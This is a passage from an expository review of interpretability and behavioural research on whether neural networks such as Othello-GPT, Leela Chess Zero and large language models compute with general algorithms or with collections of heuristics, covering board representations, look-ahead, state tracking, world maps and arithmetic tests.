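The researchers also switched these neurons off. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the neuron's own move by an average of 1.5% and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. In layer 7, the last one, it raised the probability of the neuron's own move by 15%, so the pattern neurons there normally make legal moves less likely. The last layer may be evening out the probabilities of legal moves, since moves in the training games were picked at random from the legal ones and the model does best by giving each the same probability.

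Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, regardless of the moves played. This helps the model predict legal moves because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game but often legal later. The model also tends to favour squares next to occupied ones, as the rules require, even where a move there would be illegal for other reasons.

The pattern neurons differ from the A4 rule, although the project counts both as heuristics. A pattern neuron with an F1 score above 0.99 is nearly exact. It implements part of the real rule for one square, and hundreds of these neurons together come close to implementing the whole rule, square by square. The case that the model uses a bag of fallible heuristics is therefore stronger for how it works out the board than for how it finds legal moves.

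### Replacing neurons with written rules

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activity from the board, the last move and the discs that had just changed colour. Each prediction used at most four yes-or-no questions. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

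The researchers then replaced the well-explained neurons with the decision trees that described them, and the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those neurons instead made its predictions much worse. This is a stronger test than labelling neurons, because the trees have to reproduce what the neurons contribute to the predictions.

Trees limited to four questions cannot capture some patterns. For example, a move that encloses three discs depends on five squares: the empty one, the three discs and the player's own disc at the far end. Some of the unexplained neurons may follow rules that are too long for the trees.

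In a finer test, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make the same move legal and switched off the neurons labeled with one of them. If the labels are right, the move should become less likely only when it depends on that pattern. For the 48 squares outside the central block of 16, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions with the targeted pattern, compared with 8% of those with the other pattern. So the labeled neurons matter more when the move depends on their pattern. But in most positions with the targeted pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

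The model may also use a shortcut that doesn't require the full board. From about move 30, halfway through the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a few simple cues may be enough. Editing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, which suggests it uses both the board and the shortcut.

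The model is also least reliable in late positions. Its error rate of 0.01% counts only its first choice of move. Cao and colleagues measured the probability it gives to illegal moves, which rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. A short program that applied the rules of Othello would not make these errors.

### A rule account that failed

Neurons can look as if they follow rules even when those rules don't explain the model's computation. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar tested a rule-based account of how the MLP layers compute which discs change colour. Each rule specified a square that a player already owned, a direction, and the number of discs to turn over. Maar matched neurons to these rules by comparing each neuron's average activity when a rule applied and when it didn't.

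For each move, Maar then kept the neurons that matched the relevant rules and fixed the others at their average activity. If the account were right, the model should still have turned over the correct discs. In most layers, it did no better than when Maar fixed every neuron in the layer. It did better only in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that few were fixed.

Maar calls this mild evidence against the bag-of-heuristics view. The evidence is mild because the test covered one narrow family of rules and used a loose criterion for matching neurons to those rules. Maar also checked only one example thoroughly and says the code may contain a bug. The family excludes the A4 rule, because that rule doesn't check who owns the square at the far end of the line.

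The same work gives a more general description of the attention layers. Many heads copy each square's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that turned the disc over. Suppose the network wrongly represented D3 as white after move 18, although the disc had turned black at move 16. At move 19, the heads could correct the mistake by copying the colour from move 16. A simplified version of this mechanism reproduced the effect of the real attention layers on the colour of occupied squares 82% of the time. "Copy the most recent colour" is a short rule that covers the whole board, although different heads handle different regions. The network may therefore combine a fairly general copying mechanism with many local rules.

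### Could the network do better?

A person keeps track of an Othello board by updating it after every move. A transformer can't do this within a single forward pass, because each layer can read only what earlier layers have computed. If the network finishes the board for move 20 in layer 5, its calculation for move 21 can't use that board until layer 6. Nanda and colleagues point out that passing a finished board from each move to the next would take about one layer per move, or 60 layers, while Othello-GPT has eight.

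The early layers therefore have to estimate the current board from earlier boards that the network has only partly worked out. Rules that are usually right are well suited to this, especially if later layers can correct their errors. On this argument, local heuristics may be close to the best a network of this shape can do, and their presence doesn't mean that training missed a better solution. But nobody has proved that a compact method can't fit into eight layers.

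The argument applies mainly to ownership. Once the board is known, the model can check all possible moves at once. Even then, a general rule would have to run separately for every square, so researchers who looked at one neuron at a time would see many local rules. It is partly a matter of definition whether a long list of local rules counts as an algorithm when a short rule could generate it.

Another objection is that Othello-GPT has room to store the patterns one by one. It has 16,384 neurons, about 16 for every legal-move pattern, whereas a smaller network might have to find something more general. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that even a model with one layer and one attention head can play Othello, but this ability doesn't show whether small models use more general rules or just fewer and rougher ones.

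### A world model built by heuristics

Othello-GPT has both a world model and a bag of heuristics, though people sometimes treat these as rival explanations. The world model is the board that the network represents internally, and heuristics are at least part of how the network computes it. Experiments that edit this internal board show that the network uses it to choose moves. The A4 rule shows that the network can fill in the board with a heuristic that is sometimes wrong.

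The two also differ in how much space they take to describe. Listing the board's representation takes 192 directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found a shorter description. They gave each square a vector r and each state a vector f, and used the model's activity to compute a matrix B. The score for state c on square s is then

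score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

The probe uses the same three state vectors for every square. It read the board with 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for separate directions for each square. When those separate directions were compressed to about the same size by a standard method, accuracy was only 85%. The square vectors also partly reflect the layout of the board. When Lee and colleagues looked up the squares with the most similar vectors, about 60% were neighbours on the board.

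Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT computes with these parts. Their result gives a shorter description of the board but does not reduce the number of rules that fill it in. Claude's line-breaking is similar, because Claude represents the character count with a compact curve but produces that curve from many rough estimates.

### Looking ahead in chess

Legal moves in Othello depend only on the current board, while good moves in chess often depend on what will happen several turns later. Chess programs traditionally handle this by search, trying out moves and replies and comparing the resulting positions.

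In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the judgements of Stockfish, a strong chess engine that searches through future moves. The transformer played at around grandmaster level without a search program around it. Playing strength alone doesn't show whether a network recognises familiar patterns or works through future moves inside its layers.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. They removed its search program and examined only the network that proposes moves. This network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess with one forward pass per position. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what the network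 stores at a particular square.

The researchers started from 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6, even though the rook doesn't reach h4 until later.

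To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed each puzzle slightly so that the stronger network preferred a different move but the weaker network's output barely changed. They then copied the stronger network's activity at one square at a time from the altered puzzle into the original. In layer 10, doing this for the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the square of the first move and the square they had altered, the most influential other square reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

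They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe could predict the player's later move with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line.

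### Search or stored patterns?

These experiments show that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, but not that it searches by comparing several continuations. A network that had stored many patterns several moves long could produce similar results. Suppose Leela has learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 often leads to a rook check on h4. Recognising the pattern might produce activity at both squares at once, and disturbing the activity at h4 would then make Leela less likely to choose the sacrifice.

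Some details fit this explanation. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker on the other puzzles, so the mechanism may be partly specialised for sacrifices. The square of the opponent's reply also had no comparable effect, although a search would have to consider that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation.

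Other details suggest that Leela has learned something more general than local patterns. It has 78 attention heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Jenner and colleagues report evidence that Leela uses these heads to compute what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet. Such heads can apply to positions that match no stored pattern.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer puzzles, counting each player's turn as one move. The square of the fifth move affected Leela's choice in most types of five-move puzzle, and there was weaker evidence that the square of the seventh move did so in longer ones. The head in layer 12 mattered for these later moves too, as one would expect if the model reuses a mechanism rather than storing each sequence separately.

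Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. When he disturbed the squares that mattered for one line, Leela often switched to the other. These switches are the best evidence so far that Leela computes more than one continuation, although two competing stored patterns could produce the same result.

However, the mechanism varied widely with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went elsewhere. No single head had a strong effect when the first two moves went to different squares and the third went to the same square as the second or to a new one. Some heads also behaved differently when checkmate was near. A single search procedure applied to every position would be unlikely to vary this much, so Leela may combine reusable look-ahead with patterns for particular situations.

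A model that looks ahead also doesn't always play the move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network favours the correct move at an intermediate stage but not in its final output. The paper attributes these failures to learned preferences that override look-ahead. An algorithm inside a network can therefore be one of several influences on the final answer, much like a single heuristic in a bag of heuristics.

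### Planning with feedback

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network feeds its internal state back into the same layers at every step, so it can reuse those layers to revise an unfinished plan. Neither Othello-GPT nor Leela can do this within a forward pass.

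When the researchers gave this network extra steps of computation before its first move, it solved more puzzles. A fixed set of patterns that responded only once to each position would not benefit from extra steps, so this improvement is better evidence of a planning procedure than playing strength alone. The network could still build its plan from many local rules about where to push a box next, using feedback to apply them repeatedly. A longer plan would then not require a longer description of the rules.

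## How do models keep track of a state that changes step by step?

A transformer can't reuse its layers within a forward pass as the Sokoban network does. This limits it most in state tracking, working out the current state of something from its starting state and a list of changes. Suppose there are five cups in a row and a ball under the cup in place 2. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, then the cups in places 2 and 3, and so on, for eight swaps in all. The task is to work out where the ball ends up.

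A person would follow the ball one swap at a time. A transformer that did this in a single forward pass would need about one layer per swap, for the same reason that Othello-GPT can't pass a finished board from each move to the next. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so it would need another method for lists longer than about 32 swaps.

### Combining moves in pairs

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes a shortcut. A network can work out the combined effect of two neighbouring moves without knowing where the ball is, by working it out for every place the ball could be. It can do this for all the pairs at once, then combine pairs into fours and fours into eights. Each row of the table shows where the ball ends up from each starting place.

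| Swaps | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3–4: places 1 and 4, then 3 and 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5–6: places 2 and 4, then 1 and 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7–8: places 3 and 4, then 2 and 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1–4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5–8 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1–8 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

To fill in the row for swaps 1–4, we take each result in the row for swaps 1–2 and look it up in the row for swaps 3–4. For example, swaps 1–2 move a ball from place 2 to place 1, and swaps 3–4 move it from there to place 4. Swaps 5–8 then move it to place 5. Following the ball one swap at a time takes it through places 2, 1, 1, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 and 5, so it ends in the same place.

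Eight swaps take three rounds of combining, 100 take seven and a million take 20. But the network has to carry whole rows of the table instead of a single position. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can combine changes this way for any finite automaton, a system with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for each change. They call a solution a shortcut if it gives exact answers with far fewer layers than moves.

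The pairwise method is a compact algorithm because every round uses the same rule for combining two rows. But each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so the rule has to be learned separately in every layer that uses it. With one round per layer, a 12-layer network is also limited to 4,096 moves.

### What a fixed number of layers can do

Some tasks need even fewer layers. A light switch that starts off is on after any odd number of presses, so a network only has to count the presses. One attention layer can do this by averaging over all positions, and an MLP can turn the result into "odd" or "even". Another example is tracking a person who walks back and forth in a corridor and stays put when a step would hit the wall at either end. A network can find the last time the person was at a wall and add up the steps since then.

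Liu and colleagues prove that a network with a fixed number of layers can simulate any automaton that decomposes into counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be overwritten. These include automata that track shuffles of three or four cups. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and the network may have to be extremely wide.

Shuffles of five cups don't decompose this way. A transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size could track arbitrarily long sequences of them only if two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, were the same. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve when each gate can count its active inputs. Circuits for NC¹ have simpler gates, with two inputs each, but their number of layers can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Researchers widely expect the classes to differ but haven't proved it. Tracking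 five-object shuffles is also a good general test, because every problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a problem of this kind.

This limit concerns lists of unlimited length. It doesn't prevent a 32-layer model from tracking 100 swaps, which takes only seven rounds of combining.

### Shortcuts in trained networks

Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, including five-object shuffles. The network had to give the state after each of 100 moves. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences. The networks saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so they can't have memorised every possible sequence. In the corridor task, some attention heads located the walker's last visit to a wall, as the proof suggests.

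Unusual inputs caused more errors. In the light-switch task, about half the moves in training were presses, so nearly every sequence contained between 35 and 65 of them. Accuracy fell when the researchers changed the share of presses or used sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network that updates its state after every move, stayed perfectly accurate in both tests.

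Their explanation is that the transformer counts the presses correctly but has memorised which counts are odd, and it has seen too few examples of rare counts. If so, the network follows a general method that uses a lookup table for one step. The shortcut would be exact if the table were complete, but the trained version works only for common counts.

### Two ways to track a shuffle

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied what transformers learn when trained to track rearrangements of three or five objects. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and trained it further on sequences of 100 rearrangements, each of which could move several objects at once. The trained models used one of two mechanisms.

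One mechanism resembles the pairwise method, combining groups of moves in a tree. The other adds a parity cue. A rearrangement's parity is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce, and adding the parities of the moves gives the parity of the final arrangement. Five objects have 120 possible arrangements, and knowing the parity rules out 60. With this mechanism, the model computes parity in its early layers, then finds the rest of the answer by combining moves in a tree-like way. It therefore uses a heuristic, the parity cue, alongside a more general procedure.

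To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers took pairs of sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They copied the activity at the first t positions from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model combines moves in a tree, information about the first rearrangement travels about twice as far along the sequence with each layer, so changing the answer should require copying exponentially longer stretches in deeper layers. The researchers found this pattern. Models that used parity also had a middle region where copying changed the answer only partly and left its parity wrong.

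Probe results and attention patterns were consistent with this. In models that used the parity cue, a probe could read parity from early layers. With three objects, a probe for the full answer gave the right arrangement a probability of about one third at that stage, as expected if the model has narrowed six arrangements down to three. These models also had attention heads that focused on odd rearrangements, which the tree-only models lacked.

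Which mechanism a model learned depended mainly on its family and its starting weights, and hardly at all on its size. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the tree alone if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the parity version if they started from random weights. Even the order of the training examples could change which mechanism a model learned. Models that started from random weights and trained on parity first later used the parity cue, which suggests that a heuristic learned early can shape the later solution.

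The tree-only models generally handled longer sequences better. The parity models still computed parity accurately at lengths where their full answers had become unreliable, so their errors came from the rest of the answer. Li and colleagues suspect that the models compute this part with a brittle or partly memorised rule. They warn that their tests can rule out mechanisms but can't establish exactly how a model computes. They found no sign that any model tracked the moves one at a time.

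### State tracking in large pretrained models

These experiments give the model the correct state after every move, which ordinary text rarely does. When Liu and colleagues hid more of the states during training, transformers often failed to find a good solution, while LSTMs stayed accurate. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports a similar problem with a pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which learned to track shuffles of five objects from records of Python sessions only if the records showed the state often.

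*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests models on four kinds of change, which it explains using program variables. From easiest to hardest, they are setting a variable once, overwriting it with a new value, changing it using its own old value (x = x + 5), and swapping it with another variable. Cup shuffles belong to the hardest kind. In theory, an idealised transformer whose numerical precision increases slightly with input length can handle the first three kinds but not the fourth, assuming that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

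Real models did worse than this theory allows. Transformers trained directly on the benchmark didn't generalise to longer sequences even on the easiest kind, and they failed to learn the hardest kind at the lengths used in training. Networks with recurrent parts generalised fully on the first three kinds and to a limited extent on the fourth. Pretrained open models, including two versions of Olmo 3 7B, did well on the easiest kind and worse on overwriting, and they failed completely on swaps.

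Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models handled the two easiest kinds well. On the other two, their accuracy fell steeply as the number of changes grew, to nearly zero on the hardest problems. A model using an exact method for lists of any length would not show this decline. But the pairwise method also fails when a list is too long for the model's number of layers, so the decline doesn't show that the models use unrelated heuristics.

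### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Location in a city is another state to track, since it changes with each turn. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Each route gave the start, the destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. Some models trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes for slightly altered street lengths, and others on random walks.

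Nearly 100% of the models' next turns were legal, but this is a weak test. The researchers give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without using the board state, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

Their stronger test, the compression score, works like the one with Othello openings that lead to the same board. It measures how often a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

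| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes without detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Correct routes with errors added at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so random mistakes don't explain these streets. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

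### Is the map wrong, or does the model get lost?

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the model trained on random walks. They could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections. To test whether the model uses this information, they replaced the signal for the current intersection with the signal for a different intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then usually chose the correct turn for the new position. They also found a separate signal for the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations.

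The researchers attribute the errors to overlap between the signals. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections mostly in 244 dimensions, so a signal for the wrong position can overpower a weak signal for the true one. This happens mainly on long, unusual routes when the destination is still far away. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar signals, so many of these errors are harmless. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on routes with deliberately unlikely detours rose from 63% to 72%.

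In all 146 pairs of routes examined from the compression test, the model had located both routes at the same correct intersection, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came from difficulties later in the route. A low compression score is therefore not good evidence that a model has lost track of where two routes meet.

This reply is much weaker for the models trained on shortest routes, where Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% to 17% of intersections with the same accuracy. These are also the models that broke down after a few detours, so Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks right for them.

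Longer training also helps. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that performance hadn't levelled off after one pass through the random-walk data. After six passes, an ordinary transformer had a compression score of 0.65 and produced valid routes 85% of the time with 75% detours. They also trained a version to predict its own next internal state, which encourages it to summarise the route so far in a form it can update. That version had a compression score of 0.71 and produced valid routes 95% of the time.

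Whether these tests are too demanding depends on what the model is for. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model with correct next-turn predictions after every possible route would also have recovered the map, so their tests require only perfect prediction. Training on shortest routes requires far less, because the model never has to recover from a wrong turn. Teoh and colleagues also point out that a transformer can look back at earlier tokens at any point, so ordinary training does little to make it keep a compact record of its state. The detour results matter to anyone who wants to use such a model as a map, but they don't show that it failed at the task it was trained on.

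### Orbits without the force law

A similar dispute concerns whether a model trained to predict planets' orbits learns Newton's laws. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using the true forces for 1% of the points in our solar system as examples. They argued that if the model had learned Newton's laws, it should need few examples to learn this, but its force predictions were poor.

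Vafa and colleagues also trained the transformer on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that depended only on cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law. They conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics. Its poor predictions support the view that it had no readily usable force law. The odd formulas add less support, because the search returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple law.

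In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the model received positions. The original design divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so at the start of training the model had no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, the best linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86. When positions are represented this inaccurately, it is hard to compute a force that depends on distance.

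They then trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding some noise to make the models more robust. The number of past positions a model could see determined which quantities a probe could read from it.

| Past positions available | Probe for force (R²) | Probe for shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse to the planet's path and continue it, as Kepler would have done. A model given only two positions represents the force more precisely, as a Newtonian calculation requires, but its predictions are less accurate. An ellipse is a compact description of an orbit, and it is exact in the original simulations, which left out the pull of planets on one another. A model can therefore predict these orbits with a short general rule and still fail a test for the force law.

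These results come from a simpler dataset, so they don't show that the original transformer used ellipses. The evidence for a Newtonian calculation is also only correlational. The sun's pull was the same in every simulated system, so the force depended only on the planet's position. A probe might therefore recover the force from a model that never used it.

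## Can behaviour alone show which kind of computation a model uses?

Most of the evidence so far comes from models with public weights. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of the strongest closed models, so they have to infer how those models compute from their answers. Researchers have proposed several behavioural signs of heuristics, but each has at least one other possible explanation.

| Sign | Why heuristics would produce it | What else could produce it |
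|---|---|---|
| Errors where cues conflict | The rules push towards different answers and nearly cancel | An exact method with imprecise inputs, if the conflicts are also close calls |
| Better results on common answers or wording | Training strengthens the rules that common text needs most | An exact method with an uncertain result, which the model combines with a preference for likely text |
| Decline on longer inputs | Rules learned on short inputs don't cover long ones | A small chance of error at every step, or too few layers |
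| Disturbance by irrelevant details | A detail activates a rule that doesn't apply | A misreading of the question |
| Failure on altered rules | The old rules still respond | A misunderstood instruction, or a general procedure with one fixed part |

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Comparisons between quantities in different units show how hard it is to separate these explanations. Sasaki and colleagues asked seven open models which of two lengths or masses was larger, using numbers from 0.001 to just under 10,000. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the two cues nearly cancel, leaving a margin of about −0.04. The table shows how accuracy depended on this margin in one set of tests.

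| Size of the margin | Ratio of the two quantities | Accuracy, first one smaller | Accuracy, first one larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | up to 1.6 | 79% | 75% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 88% | 87% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 3.2 to 10 | 93% | 92% |
| 1 to 2 | 10 to 100 | 100% | 100% |

The drop in accuracy when the two quantities are close fits a bag of heuristics, but an exact method carried out imprecisely would produce it too. A model that converted both quantities to metres and lost some precision on the way would confuse 1.1 m with 1.2 m more often than with 12 m.

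Sasaki and colleagues therefore tried to predict how strongly the model preferred each answer. They measured this preference, or margin, as the average log probability per token of the first answer minus that of the second. They fitted simple linear models, called surrogates, to 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 others. Each surrogate received different information about the two quantities. The table gives the share of variation in the margin that each surrogate explained (R²) for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Near-ties are comparisons with a margin of at most 0.2 in either direction.

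| Information in the surrogate | All comparisons | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Correct margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Size of each quantity on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Exact differences in number and in unit | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Only the direction of each difference | 0.82 | 0.76 |

At near-ties, the directions of the two cues predicted the model's preference far better than the correct margin did. Simpler cues, such as the first digit or the number of digits, explained at most 19% of the variation in these cases, even when combined with the units.

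When two metric lengths are nearly equal but have different units, the one with the larger number always has the smaller unit. The directions of the number and unit differences can then predict only a general lean towards one cue or the other, so a high R² means that this lean is strong. When both quantities have the same unit, the direction of the number difference gives the right answer, so any such pairs would raise R² without supporting heuristics.

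The margin's score of 0.02 at near-ties also understates its role, because a straight line is a poor model of a preference that switches sharply at zero. A small neural network given only the margin explained 36% of the variation at near-ties, compared with 74% for one given both differences. For near-ties that mixed metric and imperial lengths, the directions' predictions were worse than a constant guess.

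### Changing the two differences inside the model

Sasaki and colleagues also looked for the cues inside the model. They trained a search procedure to find two sets of directions in the model's activity, one for the difference in numbers and one for the difference in units. They took the number difference from one comparison and the unit difference from another, inserted both into a third, and checked whether the model gave the answer that the new combination implied. In a version with matched examples, it did so 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same procedure succeeded 81% of the time when it used the size of each quantity on a common scale. Random directions did no better than chance.

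This is good evidence that the model represents the two differences separately. But the researchers calculated the implied answer by adding the full differences, which is an exact rule, so the result is not evidence that the model uses them coarsely. The evidence for coarse cues therefore comes mainly from the surrogates, which don't rule out exact computation alongside the heuristics.

The result also applies to models that answer immediately. In a sample output, a reasoning model from the same family converted 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm.

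### Common answers and rare answers

A second sign of heuristics is that models do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that because models are trained to predict likely text, likelihood should affect their accuracy even on tasks where it is irrelevant.

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

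OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, did much better but showed the same pattern. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers rose from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

They also compared common tasks with rare variants. Earlier models had done much worse on the variants, but o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. But it used far more tokens for the second task, and an accuracy gap reappeared when the researchers made some of the tasks harder. For example, when all the words began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Nobody seems to have published the same tests for the leading models of 2026, so these results may no longer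 describe the best systems.

Sensitivity to likelihood doesn't rule out an algorithm. Suppose a model decodes a message letter by letter, but some letters remain uncertain. Choosing the likelier word is then sensible, as it is when a person reads bad handwriting. This causes errors only when the actual message is unlikely.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses the size of the shift to separate these possibilities. A model that moves letters one place at a time and occasionally slips should do worse with larger shifts. A model that has memorised particular ciphers should do unusually well with a shift of 13, the most common one in online text. A preference for likely text should raise accuracy on likely messages. The paper reports all three patterns together. Models that wrote out their steps seem to have combined a noisy procedure with memorised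 cases and a preference for likely text, so neither heuristics nor an algorithm alone would fully describe their computation.

### Addition in another base

Another approach is to change one rule of a familiar task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes several of these counterfactual tasks, including two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. To add 45 and 37 in base 9, we start with 5 + 7, which makes one nine with 3 left over. We write 3 and carry 1, and the answer is 83. In base 10 it would be 82.

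Schoolbook addition needs only one change to work in base 9, carrying at nine instead of ten, whereas a collection of base-10 heuristics needs many. For example, the rule that numbers ending in 5 and 7 have a sum ending in 2 fails in base 9. Models from 2023 did worse in unfamiliar bases, which suggested that their skill was partly specific to base 10. Researchers also asked the models which number comes next in each base, to check that they understood the instruction.

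Some sums have the same digits in base 9 and base 10, so a correct answer doesn't always show that the model added in base 9. When the digits in each column add up to less than nine, as in 23 + 41 = 64, ordinary base-10 addition gives the right answer. This is true of about 24% of pairs of two-digit base-9 numbers, so a model that ignored the instruction to use base 9 could still score about 24% on a random sample. Only the remaining problems can show which base the model used.

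In a related test two years later, the failures of 2023 had largely disappeared. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in an experiment with non-decimal bases, even when random tokens replaced the letters in the problems.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes a newer model's response to the original kind of question. Asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, the model added the columns and got 146. It also converted both numbers to base 10, added 48 and 35 to get 83, and confirmed that this is 146 in base 7. One correct response can't establish how accurate the model is, but it shows that a model can write out a general method for an unusual base even if its single-step arithmetic relies on base-10 rules.

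### New numbers in old word problems

The best-known behavioural argument against reasoning in language models comes from Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant detail that looked relevant. The table gives the results for four of the 25 models they tested.

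| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 92% | 72% | 54% |
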